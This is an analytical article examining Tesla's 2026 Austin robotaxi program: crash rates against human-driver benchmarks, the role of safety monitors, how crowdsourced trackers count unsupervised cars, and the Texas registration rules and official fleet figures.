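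Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that drivers do not report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. About 72% of the crashes that police record involve only property damage. Together, these figures imply about 2.2 crashes for every one in police records, or one crash every 226,000 miles. That is close to both of the other benchmarks, so the estimate of one per 200,000 miles is at least reasonable.

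But both of these figures count each crash once, however many vehicles are in it, while Tesla's count goes up by one for each robotaxi in a crash. The figure of around 500,000 miles per crash comes from police records, which show about six million crashes a year in the United States over some 3.3 trillion miles of driving. A collision between two human drivers is one crash in those records, although each driver has had one. If the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, a human driver is in a crash of some kind about every 126,000 miles, and the robotaxis crash 2.2 times as often. None of the articles that repeated the comparison made this correction.

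Tesla's benchmark does count vehicles, so it avoids that problem, but it has others. Tesla had no direct count of Americans' minor collisions, so it estimated them from major ones. It took the miles driven by all vehicles in the United States from the Federal Highway Administration and divided them by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car had to be towed, which came from an NHTSA sample of police reports. This gave one major collision per 699,000 miles. Tesla then assumed that all American drivers have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as its own customers do when driving their Teslas manually. The two published figures imply about three minor collisions for each major one.

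The 229,000-mile figure is therefore an estimate for the average American driver that depends on how Tesla owners crash. Fortune's Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, mistook it for the crash record of Tesla drivers. By Tesla's count, those drivers do much better than the average American. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that, in Tesla's February 2026 data update, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one major collision per 2.2 million miles, while American drivers in general had one per 660,000 miles.

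Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, explained that part of that difference comes from the cars and from how crashes are counted. He was criticizing Tesla's claims for the version of FSD that owners use, three months before anyone applied the same benchmark to the robotaxis. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new car has. Tesla also counts a major collision in its own cars mostly when an air bag or another single-use restraint fires, while the national figure includes cars in crashes that required a tow, even if no air bag opened. Both the older cars and the broader count make human drivers look worse. With a benchmark that corrected for them, the robotaxis' crash rate would be more than four times the human rate.

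The smallest crashes have the opposite effect. Tesla's cars detect collisions with on-board sensors, which may not register a touch at 1 or 2 mph in a customer's car, but when a robotaxi hits something that gently, Tesla has to report it even if the damage is under $1,000. The public data don't show how many of the 14 crashes would count as minor collisions on Tesla's own scale. A rough test is to count only the six crashes in which the robotaxi was moving at 6 mph or more. Over 800,000 miles, that reduces the ratio to 1.7, with a 95% range from 0.6 to 3.7. The range includes 1, so on this count the robotaxis might have been no worse than human drivers.

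The test makes the ratio too low, because it also discards the four crashes in which the robotaxi was standing still. Tesla's human figure counts collisions regardless of blame, including those in which a car is hit while waiting at a red light. Crashes like these therefore have to be counted for the robotaxis too, or removed for both. That applies even to the January crash, in which EVXL thought the bus driver was almost certainly at fault. With the four included, there are ten crashes and the ratio is 2.9.

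### Where the cars drove

The benchmark also mixes all kinds of roads. Robotaxis drive mostly on city streets, where drivers have more collisions per mile than on highways. Koopman cites Tesla's separate figures for major collisions by human drivers, which are one per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. If minor collisions follow the same pattern, an average driver off the highway has a minor collision about every 165,000 miles, and the robotaxis' ratio falls from 4.0 to 2.9. The real adjustment could be larger, since parking lots and tight streets probably produce more bumps than serious crashes.

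Tesla's split between road types has the same weakness as its figure for minor collisions. The national data do not divide roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla applied the pattern from its own manually driven cars. Koopman also found the definition of a highway unclear. Some correction for road type is still necessary, though, and every reasonable one favors the robotaxis.

Counting only the six faster crashes and also using the city benchmark lowers the ratio to 1.2, close to parity. With the same two adjustments, the ratio rises to about 2 if the Austin cars kept their July to October pace and drove only 480,000 miles. A critic and a defender of Tesla could each choose defensible assumptions and reach very different ratios, and the records available in February would not have shown which of them was right.

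Waymo's record shows that the comparison includes a lot of trivial contact. EV Powered gives Waymo one reported accident every 98,000 miles, which by the same method would make it more than twice as crash-prone as people, yet the research that Electrek cites found that Waymo reduces injury crashes by 80%.

Because of this, "four times the human rate" gives the public little information about danger, though Tesla still had the worse rate on the same kind of report. By Tesla's figures, an average driver would have about one major collision in 800,000 miles, which is far too few for a useful comparison. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026), in Fortune, quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who thought it was still unknown whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. A fair test would need the same streets,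 the same hours and the same threshold for counting a crash.

Tesla did not offer a better comparison or respond to requests for comment from Fortune, Gizmodo or CBS News. On its safety page, it acknowledges that unreported crashes and differences in how it and the government collect data could make its national average too high or too low. Tesla built that average to show how well customers' cars do with FSD and has advertised with it, so the company is poorly placed to complain when others compare the robotaxis against it.

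### A monitor in the car

Electrek and Jalopnik both thought the monitors made the figure more damning. A monitor can stop the car when it is about to hit something, so the software alone would probably have crashed more often than once every 57,000 miles. There is good evidence that monitors stepped in, as with the train and the delivery truck in the summer of 2025. Those interventions don't appear in NHTSA's records because the cars hit nothing.

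Tesla has not published how often the monitors intervened or how many of those interventions prevented a crash, so how much they lowered the crash rate is unknown. They could do little about six of the 14 crashes. In four, the car was stationary, and a monitor in the front passenger seat can't move a stationary car out of the way of, for example, a bus. In two, the car was backing up, and the monitor would have had trouble judging the distance to an object behind it, such as a pole. In the other eight, the monitor either reacted too late or did not see the collision coming.

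The figure is a crash rate from before January 22, so it isn't a minimum for the unsupervised cars that came later, which could have crashed more or less often. Nobody on board could stop those cars, which might have made them more dangerous than the earlier fleet. But Tesla chose which cars would run without a monitor, as well as where and in what weather. It also had chase cars following at least some of them and could change the software at any time, so they might have been safer.

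The figure describes cars with monitors, with one small possible exception. Tesla had been testing cars with nobody inside since mid-December, and Bloomberg could not establish whether any of the five latest crashes involved a car without a monitor. The dates rule out a public ride without a monitor, but an empty test car could have backed into a pole.

Electrek was especially troubled that Tesla removed the monitors from some cars just after four crashes in the first half of January. The timing does look bad, but the robotaxi was moving at 4 mph or less in all four crashes and was stationary in one. Tesla knew what the withheld narratives said and may have had good reason to think the crashes had no bearing on whether a monitor was needed. Nobody else could reach that conclusion without seeing the narratives.

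By March, the unsupervised cars had driven too few miles to calculate a crash rate for them. If all eight cars then on record had each driven 100 miles a day, they would have averaged one crash about every ten weeks at a rate of one per 57,000 miles, and one in more than nine months at Tesla's figure for human drivers. Jalopnik published its article less than ten weeks after the first public ride without a monitor, and by then it could find only four of the eight cars.

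## March 2026: how the count of four was made and what it could show

Jalopnik reached the count of four by subtraction in its March 13, 2026, article. Robotaxi Tracker had recorded eight unsupervised cars in Austin since January, and "at least four" of them had no reported sightings in the previous 30 days.

Jalopnik hedged its conclusion, writing in the headline that the fleet "appears" to have been cut and in the text that the lack of sightings is "suggesting" a fleet of four. In the rest of the article, Jalopnik mocks Tesla and Musk, calling the Austin fleet "probably 37 Tesla robotaxis too many" and asking whether Musk is "nothing more than an incredibly wealthy conman". The tone doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the conclusion still goes further than they support. If at least four cars were missing, at most four were left, not necessarily "just four". The word "cut" also implies that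 Tesla decided to withdraw the cars, but the tracker shows only when somebody last reported them.

Thirty days before March 13 was February 11, so the missing cars were last reported within three weeks of the first public rides on January 22. If Tesla withdrew them, it probably did so about a month before Jalopnik noticed. Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' status check* had already reported on February 16 that unsupervised rides had disappeared from the tracker within a week of Musk's announcement. The few available since then were limited to a small corridor along South Congress Avenue and Lamar. David Moss, whose first 42 rides all had a monitor, needed 58 before he got one without.

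Others who looked at the tracker that month reported an even lower number. On March 7, a contributor to *Tracking Tesla's Progress on Autonomy and Robotics* (2026), a thread on the Motley Fool's investor forum, wrote that only one of the eight cars was still operating. On March 16, Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) put the number at one "at a time". These figures can be reconciled with Jalopnik's if Tesla sent out one car at a time but not always the same one. Observers could then see four different cars over a month but never more than one in an afternoon.

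### Where the data come from

Anyone who spots a robotaxi can sign in to Robotaxi Tracker and submit its license plate, the service area and at least one photo. Moderators then check that the plate has the right format, the photo looks authentic and the car isn't already listed, according to the April 11, 2026 version of Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*. Once they approve it, the car gets a "first spotted" date. Later sightings submitted with a photo, and rides that passengers log with a screenshot, move its "last spotted" date forward.

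These checks should catch most false and duplicate entries, but they can't add a car that nobody has submitted. The site warns that its figures "may significantly undercount the actual fleet size". In August 2026, it was listing 28 active unsupervised cars across six markets when its creator revised his data sources and found 54 in Austin alone, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Tesla was also expanding at the time, so undercounting explains only part of the difference.

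The unsupervised count is also hard to verify. For each car, the site records the plate, dates, colors, service area, company and number of trips, but not whether an employee was on board. The *Methodology* doesn't explain how moderators decide that a car is unsupervised. A good photo can show an empty front seat on one trip, but Tesla can put a monitor back in the same car the next morning. The site also deletes the photos after approval to protect the people who sent them, so nobody else can check them later.

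In December 2025, several outlets wrote about a different kind of tracker, which Ethan McKanna, the Texas A&M student, had built by studying Tesla's app. As he explained to Electrek for *Tesla’s Robotaxi project in Austin is much smaller than Musk claims* (2025), he had found the part of the app that shows riders an estimated waiting time before they book. Every five minutes, his server requested that estimate for about ten points in each service area and stored the result. He counted the service as available at a point if the app gave a waiting time, and as unavailable if it returned "high service demand" or an error. Over one week that December, the Austin service was unavailable about 60% of the time.

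Waiting times show how well a service is working but not which car would come, so the count of 32 different cars that Electrek credited to McKanna's tool almost certainly came from license plates. Three weeks earlier, CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* took its figure from a crowdsourced tracker that seemed to rely on people writing down plates. A count of 29 at the start of December fits well with 32 near the end.

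The plate list and the waiting-time tool are both part of one site, Robotaxi Tracker. Apple's App Store names McKanna as its developer, and McKanna (2026) signed the site's *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Feb 20, 2026)*. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker* (2026), a post on the blog of a Tesla accessories shop, seems to be mistaken in attributing the site to Whole Mars Catalog, an X account that was asking riders to send in their receipts.

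McKanna's December count and Jalopnik's March count aren't independent evidence, because a flaw in the way the site collects sightings would affect both. The Next Web also reported that McKanna spent the summer of 2026 as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team. The internship came after the March count but is relevant to the later ones.

Robotaxi Tracker also uses the waiting times to estimate how many cars are out at once. It converts each waiting time into the distance a car could cover in that time. Suppose the app offers a three-minute wait at two points that are 20 minutes apart. One car can't be near both, so at least two must be out. The site gets a lower bound by looking for the largest group of points in which no two could share a car. For an upper bound, it places imaginary cars at the points and finds the fewest that could reach them all within the waiting times offered. It then publishes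 the geometric mean of the two bounds, so bounds of two and eight would give an estimate of four. This method doesn't depend on people photographing cars in the street. However, it counts cars with and without a monitor together, so it couldn't confirm or refute Jalopnik's figure.

### Four ways to count one fleet

People have counted Tesla's unsupervised cars in four ways, often without saying which they used. The table gives a figure for each from May 2026, when all of these cars were in Texas.

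| Count | Which cars it includes | Texas, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Every distinct car ever recorded as unsupervised, including cars since withdrawn | At least 39 |
| 30-day active | Distinct cars recorded in the last 30 days | 33 |
| 7-day active | Distinct cars recorded in the last 7 days | 20 |
| Registered | Cars that Tesla has listed with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles for driverless operation, whether or not they carry riders | 42 |

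CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) found 39 cars on the tracker in the middle of the month, so the cumulative count was at least 39. Both active counts come from Carscoops, and the registered count comes from Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Sources supported both 20 and 42 as the number of unsupervised cars Tesla had in late May, so critics could have cited the lower figure and supporters the higher one.

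Jalopnik compared a cumulative count of eight cars with a count of four active in the previous 30 days. A cumulative count can't go down, so the gap between the two counts grows whenever Tesla replaces a car, even if the number in service stays the same. Suppose Tesla had run four unsupervised cars in January and replaced them with four others in early February. In March the tracker would have shown eight cars ever recorded but only four seen in the previous 30 days, and Jalopnik's headline would have been the same. To show a fall, Jalopnik needed to compare the March active count with one from early February.

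Electrek made the same kind of comparison in May. Its article *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* compared 20 cars active in the last seven days with a cumulative count of 25 from late April. The seven-day count in late April was about 17, so by that measure the unsupervised fleet had grown.

Jalopnik's figure of 37 for the whole Austin fleet must also be an active count, because the forum contributor reported that 89 robotaxis had entered operation by March 7 and that 45 of those had been in service within the last month. The unsupervised share of the fleet was therefore four cars out of 37, or about 11%, rather than eight out of 37.

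An active count can also be too high. If someone photographs a car and Tesla withdraws it the next day, the car stays in the 30-day count for another month. In March, no official figure was available to check the count against, because the Texas rules that made Tesla register its cars took effect only on May 28.

### How easily observers could miss a car

The missing cars may also have stayed in service without anyone reporting them. This is more likely if people rarely report a typical car.

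If sightings of a car happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per day, the chance that nobody reports it for 30 days is e^(−30*r*). For a car sighted once every ten days on average (*r* = 0.1), that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. The chance rises steeply as sightings become rarer.

| Average sightings per car per day | Chance of missing one car for 30 days | Chance of missing four particular cars | Chance of missing at least four out of eight |
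|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.0006% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.25% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 55% | 9% | 74% |

The third column raises the chance for one car to the fourth power. At 0.05 sightings a day, that gives 0.25%, which would seem to rule out bad luck if someone had picked the four cars in advance. But Jalopnik looked at eight cars and found four or more missing, and there are 70 ways to choose four cars out of eight. The last column allows for this and gives 8% at the same sighting rate, which is low but not negligible.

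Both columns also assume that the sightings are independent, which they probably aren't. The unsupervised cars shared one small corridor, so an enthusiast who stayed away from it for a month would miss them all. Electrek reported that the service shuts down when it rains, which takes every car off the street on the same days. A few keen spotters may send in most of the reports, and if moderators fall behind, the dates for all the cars become outdated at once. Such factors make it more likely that several cars go unseen together. In the extreme case, where observers see either all the cars or none, the chance of missing four is 22%, the same as the chance of missing one, instead of 0.25%.

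Two sources give rough estimates of the actual sighting rate. The forum contributor calculated that it takes about 28 days to be 95% confident of having seen every active car. That implies 0.11 sightings per car per day if the 95% applies to a single car, or about 0.24 if it applies to all 45 active cars together. In the May figures from Carscoops, people had reported 33 unsupervised cars within 30 days, 20 of them within the last seven. If all 33 were in steady service and equally easy to spot, the rate was about 0.13, close to the single-car figure.

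At rates like these, observers would hardly ever miss four of eight cars that were working regularly. At least some of the missing cars had therefore probably stopped carrying passengers, or were carrying them much less often.

Each car may have been on the road much less often, though, because Electrek reported that Tesla had only one unsupervised car out at a time. If Tesla rotated eight such cars, each would be on the road an eighth of the time, and a rate of 0.13 sightings per car per day would fall to 0.016. Over 30 days, the tracker would be expected to pick up about three of the eight, which is close to what Jalopnik found, even if Tesla had withdrawn none. People were making a special effort to find unsupervised cars, which would raise the number of sightings, but nobody knows by how much. The tracker's data for March could not distinguish a fleet that had shrunk to four from a pool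 of eight that Tesla was using sparingly.

### Why the cars might have disappeared

Tesla did not publicly explain the missing cars, and it had never said how many unsupervised cars there were. On January 28, Musk told investors that Tesla was giving "randomly selected paid rides" without a safety driver in Austin, according to Fortune (2026), but he didn't give an exact number of cars, and Elluswamy had said only "a few". On the earnings call in April, Musk said that the "limiting factor for expansion is really rigorous validation", according to the transcript published by Equibles. That explains why Tesla was slow to add cars, but not why some would disappear.

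There is no direct evidence that Tesla withdrew the cars because they were unsafe, but it is reasonable to suspect it. Tesla had removed the monitors soon after a run of crashes, and Electrek thought it kept the cars in a small area to limit the risk of accidents. If a car with nobody on board had made a worrying mistake, Tesla might well have taken several cars off the road while it fixed the software. By the end of March, however, Tesla had enlarged the area in which unsupervised cars could drive. It probably would not have done so with a serious fault unfixed, though it could have found and fixed one before then.

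Crash damage can't explain much of the absence. NHTSA's March release, which covered a period extending past the last sightings of the missing cars, added only one Tesla crash, at 9 mph in January. Even if that car was unsupervised, which the public record didn't show, the crash would account for only one of the four missing cars. Ordinary maintenance would seldom keep a car off the road for more than a month.

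Tesla could also have put monitors back in the cars. The cars were ordinary Model Ys, so this only required an employee to sit in each one. Electrek already thought in late January that monitors were back for most rides.

Whether a car that returned to monitored service would seem to disappear depends on how the tracker records sightings. In August, McKanna mentioned plates that the site had previously marked as supervised, which suggests that the site labels cars rather than individual trips. If so, a photo of the car with a monitor inside would still have updated its "last spotted" date, and a missing car was one that nobody had seen with or without a monitor. If the site counted only sightings without a monitor, a return to monitored service would be the simplest explanation for the missing cars.

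Tesla was also replacing cars throughout the fleet. Electrek attributed most of the new plates that appeared in Austin in January to Tesla bringing in newer Model Ys with added hardware. The forum figures are consistent with this, since 44 of the 89 robotaxis on record had not been in service within the last month. That is about half, the same proportion as four of the eight unsupervised cars. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the 89 had more than eight months to drop out and the unsupervised cars had only seven weeks. Still, it was normal for a Tesla robotaxi in Austin to disappear from the tracker, with or without a monitor.

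Finally, fewer people may have been looking, because the search for an unsupervised car lost some of its appeal once Moss and others had succeeded. But spotters still reported enough cars to keep the city's total at 37, so interest in the fleet as a whole hadn't collapsed. A drop in attention could explain the count of four only if it was concentrated on the few streets where the unsupervised cars drove.

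These records best fit Tesla replacing cars or using them in turn, perhaps while also returning some to monitored service. Tesla was already doing these things or could do them at no cost, and they don't require an event for which there is no other evidence. It is still possible that Tesla withdrew cars for safety reasons. Tesla could have settled the question by publishing the number of unsupervised cars in service each week.

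### Late March and April

By March 31, the estimate had risen to between four and eight unsupervised cars, in a total Austin fleet of 37 to 42, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin*. The article also reported that remote monitoring seemed to have replaced the chase cars. If so, adding robotaxis had become cheaper.

On April 8, Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Hits 10 Unsupervised Model Ys* (2026) gave ten as the highest number so far, after a range of four to nine in late March. Basenor took the figure from a post on X and read it as a sign that Tesla was growing more confident in the software. But if ten was a cumulative count, Tesla had added only two cars to the eight that Jalopnik reported, and some of the ten might no longer have been running.

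The figures for the end of April are clearer. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* gave a cumulative count of 25 unsupervised cars, with 19 in Austin and three each in Dallas and Houston, where Tesla had started on April 18. About 17 of the 25 had been active in the previous seven days. At least about 11 of those were in Austin, even if all six cars in Dallas and Houston were active. Seven weeks after Jalopnik's article, Tesla therefore had more unsupervised cars active in Austin in one week than the tracker had recorded there in total by mid-March.

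## April to June 2026: more cars, a second decline and the first official count

Tesla had 10 recorded unsupervised cars in Austin on April 8, 13 in the middle of the month and 19 by the end of it. The new services in Dallas and Houston started on April 18 with one car each and had three each when Electrek gave its cumulative count of 25.

Rides in the new cities were hard to get because there were so few cars. A reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a 5-mile trip that normally takes 20 minutes, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026). The app offered no car for 36 minutes, then one that was 19 minutes away. The car avoided the expressway, spent almost 35 minutes on city streets and stopped a 15-minute walk from City Hall. A support agent said the area was "restricted", although it was inside Tesla's published service map. On another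 trip, the car missed the same left turn four times and made it only after the reporter described the problem to a remote attendant. In Houston, a second reporter got one ride, but the app canceled her next one and she found no other car in half an hour of trying.

### Growing or shrinking?

In May, two websites used data from the same source, Robotaxi Tracker, and reached opposite conclusions. On May 13, CleanTechnica reported that the number of unsupervised cars "IS growing" and put it at 39. About two weeks later, Electrek wrote that the fleet was "actually shrinking" and put it at 20, with 14 in Austin and three each in Dallas and Houston.

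CleanTechnica's figure of 39 cars is more like a cumulative count than the number "on the road today", as CleanTechnica described it. On May 29, *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That* (Dnistran, 2026) reported that the tracker still listed 39 cars. Carscoops' figures for late May showed only 33 seen in the previous 30 days, so the list must have included several cars that nobody had reported for a month. Electrek's figure of 20 counted the cars seen in the week to May 26.

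Setting the figures out by type of count removes most of the contradiction.

| Unsupervised cars in Texas | Cumulative or listed | Active, last 30 days | Active, last 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March (Austin only) | 8 | At most 4 | No figure |
| End of April | 25 | No figure | About 17 |
| Mid-May | 39 | No figure | No figure |
| Late May | 39 | 33 | 20 |

Every column that allows a comparison shows growth. The 30-day count rose from four to 33 in about ten weeks, and the seven-day count rose slightly in a month. Electrek reported a decline because it compared a seven-day count with a cumulative one, and its reported fall in Austin from 19 to 14 has the same flaw. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) made the drop look steeper by treating the figure of 39 as a peak in active cars.

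Electrek also said a chart on the tracker showed that the unsupervised fleet had peaked in late March or early April. But the highest count reported by April 8 was ten, half the number Electrek found active in late May. Nobody published a seven-day count for the middle of May, so the fleet may still have dipped briefly in the second half of the month.

CleanTechnica was therefore right about the direction, and Electrek was right that few cars were out in a given week. The make-up of the Austin fleet had changed more than its size. In March, about four of the 37 active robotaxis ran without a monitor. By mid-May, CleanTechnica found 27 unsupervised cars among 48 carrying riders. The total of 48 is close to the "about 50" that Austin officials gave in a presentation cited by Reuters, which suggests the tracker was missing few of the city's robotaxis by then.

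### From 165 cars to 34

Electrek also reported a larger drop, from 165 cars at the end of April to 34 in late May, across all of Tesla's ride services, including the Bay Area cars with a driver at the wheel. Most of that drop was in the Bay Area, where the count fell from 107 to nine. In Texas, it fell from 58 to 25.

However, the April figure covered cars seen in the last 30 days, and the May figure covered only the last seven days. A shorter window produces a smaller count even if nothing changes on the road, and the effect is largest where people rarely report the cars. For the unsupervised cars in Texas, the seven-day count in May was about 60% of the 30-day count. If the same ratio held for all 165 cars counted in April, a seven-day count that month would have been about 100, so the change of window would explain about half of the fall.

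The shorter window probably explains more of the fall in the Bay Area. Dnistran put Tesla's fleet there at roughly 580 cars, so spotters would have seen fewer than one in five of them in a month. When sightings are that rare, nearly every one is of a different car, so 107 cars in 30 days corresponds to about 25 in seven days. On that assumption, the window explains about 80% of the total fall.

Electrek wrote that the 30-day chart "still looks terrible" too, so the window can't be the whole explanation. The rest could be a real decline or a loss of interest among the people who send in sightings. In *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, an article in a Chinese business daily, Liu (2026) stated that Tesla had withdrawn 158 Bay Area cars, but gave no source. Liu also wrote that all 20 active unsupervised cars were in Austin, when six were elsewhere.

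Tesla's mileage suggests otherwise. Its services added about 900,000 paid miles between April and June, roughly the same as in the first quarter, and most of those miles probably came from the Bay Area. If Tesla had taken more than nine-tenths of its cars there off the road by late May, the quarterly total should have dropped noticeably. In any case, the 98 cars all had drivers, so they aren't evidence about driverless operation.

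### What Texas began to require

Until May 28, 2026, Texas required little of companies' self-driving cars beyond cameras, insurance and the ability to obey traffic laws, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026).

The Texas legislature changed this in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807. The law took effect that September, but state agencies still had to write the detailed rules. The last of these came into force on February 27, 2026, and enforcement began 90 days later, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Companies could apply for authorization starting April 21, according to TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026).

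A company now needs the department's authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. It must state that each vehicle:

- can obey Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including safety standards;
- can bring itself to a stable stop in a safer state if the system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
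- has the required insurance.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* also requires the company to give the Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, a plan for emergency crews that explains how to reach the company's support staff, tow the car and tell whether the software is driving. Austin's fire department was still waiting for such a guide from Tesla a few weeks before the 2025 launch.

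These are the company's own statements. TxDMV must by law approve any complete application, and no driving test or evidence of a safety record is required. The authorization is free and never expires. The company must describe its vehicles and report any material change within 30 days, but the law doesn't require it to disclose miles, trips or how often its remote staff step in.

TxDMV can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization. It can act immediately if a company fails to update its paperwork, but the process is much slower for an unsafe vehicle. The department must first find that the vehicle is not in safe condition and that its driving has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It then notifies the company and gives it a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company doesn't certify a fix, the department issues a decision, and the company has ten days to ask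 for a review. After the review, the company can request a hearing. If the state does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

A robotaxi that blocks a junction or drops people in the wrong place will rarely meet that standard, and TxDMV says it is unlikely to act on lesser complaints. Police can still enforce traffic law, and any ticket goes to the company. Cathie Wood, an investor and longtime supporter of Musk, described a robotaxi ride in June as "remarkable" except that Tesla got a $75 ticket. A company commits a separate misdemeanor each day it operates without authorization. Cities are still not allowed to write their own rules for self-driving cars.

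The most useful part of the law for outsiders was a public web page where anyone can check a company's authorization or file a safety complaint. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced the page, and the same system shows how many vehicles each company has registered.

### Forty-two cars

The first figures appeared on May 28, when Bloomberg reported 42 vehicles for Tesla and 577 for Waymo. Quartz (2026) also listed three other self-driving vehicle companies.

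| Company | Vehicles registered in Texas, late May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 577 |
| Avride | 317 |
| Nuro | 47 |
| Tesla | 42 |
| Zoox (Amazon) | 35 |

Waymo had nearly 14 times as many registered vehicles as Tesla, but they were spread over four Texas cities. The gap was smaller in Austin, where the city's presentation listed more than 250 Waymo cars, about five times Tesla's total, including cars with and without monitors. The table also doesn't compare the service the companies provide, because a registered vehicle may be parked, in testing or carrying passengers.

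Robotaxi Tracker's count was close to the official one in its first real test. Spotters had listed 39 unsupervised cars in Texas by mid-May, and the register showed 42 two weeks later. The register doesn't divide the cars by city, so it couldn't confirm the site's local figures.

Spotters' sightings suggest that most of the 42 registered cars were carrying passengers. Spotters saw 20 cars in seven days and 33 in 30 days. If sightings are random and every car is equally easy to spot, about 34 cars were in regular use. This estimate is rough, partly because Tesla was adding cars during the month. EVXL went too far in concluding from the seven-day count that fewer than half of the registered cars were working, since spotters don't see every working car each week.

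It is less clear whether the 42 included robotaxis with a monitor. The law covers driving "without a human driver" and defines a driver as someone in the car who controls at least part of the driving. A monitor who can only stop the car may or may not count as a driver. Tesla had around 60 robotaxis, with about 50 in Austin and a handful in each of the other two cities, so it had apparently left many of the monitored ones off the list. By June 9, it had registered 59, according to another Bloomberg article, *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the 17 additions may already have been operating with monitors, in which case the robotaxi fleet grew by fewer than 17 cars.

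The registration also renewed an argument about how to classify Tesla's software. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) pointed out that Tesla had certified its cars as Level 4 after previously classifying them as Level 2. The Level 2 label applied to the Bay Area service. In November 2025, Tesla lawyer Casey Blaine told California's regulator that the Bay Area cars, unlike those in Texas, used software "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". The two classifications are therefore consistent, though Tesla makes them easy to confuse by offering both services in one app under one name. EVXL's claim that the Level 4 certification applies only to the Cybercab can't be right, because the law covers every car that Tesla runs commercially without a driver, and in May its passengers were riding in Model Ys.

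### The whole of Austin

On June 3, Tesla announced that unsupervised cars now covered "the entire Austin Metro area". Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026) reported that they had previously been confined to a small part of South Austin, while robotaxis with monitors served the rest of Tesla's territory. Electrek calculated that the unsupervised cars might now have to cover "thousands of square miles". But Elluswamy described the change as opening the whole Austin geofence, the area where Tesla already offered rides, which is much smaller than the metropolitan area used in official statistics.

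Tesla had 20 active unsupervised cars in Texas, 14 of them in Austin. Electrek's article gives both 20 and 14 as the number in Austin.

Tesla's announcement did not add territory to the service as a whole, because riders across Austin could already call a robotaxi. It let the app send an unsupervised car to places where only a monitored one could go before. Electrek expected "extraordinary" waits, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) also suggested that a larger area could make waits worse. That reasoning is sound for a fleet that has to serve new territory by itself, since spreading the same number of cars evenly over four times the area puts the nearest one twice as far away on average. With monitored cars also in service, the change should help riders outside South Austin and may lengthen waits inside it, where the unsupervised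 cars had been concentrated.

Waits were already long in April, when a Reuters reporter checked the Austin app eight times a day for three weeks. No car was available in 27% of the checks. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time, and at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter of the checks. Availability was still better than in December, when McKanna's tool recorded the service as unavailable about 60% of the time, although the methods differed.

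No comparable survey followed the June extension. A Bloomberg reporter who tried the service around that time waited up to 30 minutes for a car and at times could not book one through the app. One car arrived but did not start the trip, and the remote assistant told the reporter to order another, which was 13 minutes away. Three of the reporter's ten rides had a monitor in the front seat. The extension allowed Tesla to run without monitors anywhere in its Austin territory, but there is no sign that it did so on every ride.

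### Why Tesla held back

On Tesla's earnings call of April 22, 2026, an investor asked why the company didn't deploy thousands of cars to gather safety data faster. Elluswamy answered that Tesla was enlarging its own test fleet but could also learn from customers' cars, which had driven nearly 10 billion miles on FSD (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Whenever a test driver steps in, Tesla simulates what would have happened otherwise and uses the results to decide whether to expand. This is a sensible way to look for faults without exposing passengers to them. But customers' cars have a driver who takes over when something goes wrong, so their miles are weaker evidence of how the cars would perform without one.

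Musk's other reason was that better software was coming. He called version 14.3 of FSD "the last piece of the puzzle" for unsupervised driving, and Elluswamy confirmed that the robotaxis were running variants of it. Version 15, a complete rewrite, would follow by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Musk thought it wrong to deploy robotaxis at very large scale while Tesla knew of improvements that would make them safer. In the meantime, he hoped to have small fleets in "a dozen or so states" by the end of the year.

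Waiting for safer software is easy to defend, but Tesla could give that reason indefinitely, since it will always have a better version in development. Electrek noted that Musk had tied growth to earlier updates, and that the growth did not follow when they arrived.

Later in the call, Musk said that what mostly limited wider deployment was "not safety issues but convenience issues". He said the cars were so cautious that they got stuck. Some would not cross railroad tracks. Others waited at a broken traffic light that never turned green, or kept circling the block because construction had closed the road they needed to take. Musk also described a dozen or more robotaxis lined up in a left-turn lane behind a bus that a Waymo had hit, waiting for the bus to move.

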